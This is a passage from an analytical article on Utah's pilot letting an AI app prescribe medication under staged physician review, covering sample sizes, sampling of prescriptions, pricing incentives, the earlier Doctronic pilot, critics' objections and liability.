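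However, these patient numbers are small for detecting rare serious harms. If no serious harm occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if none occurs among 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but the same numbers would provide little evidence about riskier drugs. Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, especially if they see the AI's choice before making their own. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, so the company expected to meet the target from the start.

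Once the third stage begins, the monthly sample may miss rare mistakes. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Physicians would learn of some others when patients report side effects, but a useless prescription might go unnoticed because the patient gives up.

The price helps explain why a company would want to reach that stage. Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month. If a physician takes two minutes over each prescription and costs $150 an hour, two approvals cost $10, or about two months of fees. The company could hardly operate permanently in the first stage at that price, so the physician's time is a cost of entering the market.

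Utah's earlier pilot shows that the supervised stage can last longer than a company expects. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for common drugs. About three months after it went live, physicians were still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had received no reports of serious incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied the next day that it would try to address the concerns (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It has also tightened the conditions for moving beyond this stage, raising the requirement from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each group of drugs.

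The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to the staging. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous", which accurately describes Nolla's second and third stages. Whether this is a fault depends on how many errors continuous review would have caught. The first stage could help measure that if the state publishes the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told *ASCO AI in Oncology* that Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and that it is unclear whether federal law treats the app as a medical device that needs approval, or allows an AI to prescribe at all.

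At every stage, a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record for every prescription. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must insure against claims or cover them itself. In the third stage, physicians might therefore look at little more than 10% of prescriptions, even though a named physician is responsible for all of them. Whether that physician becomes a moral crumple zone will depend on how much control they have over the treatment rules and whether the app is paused. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it.
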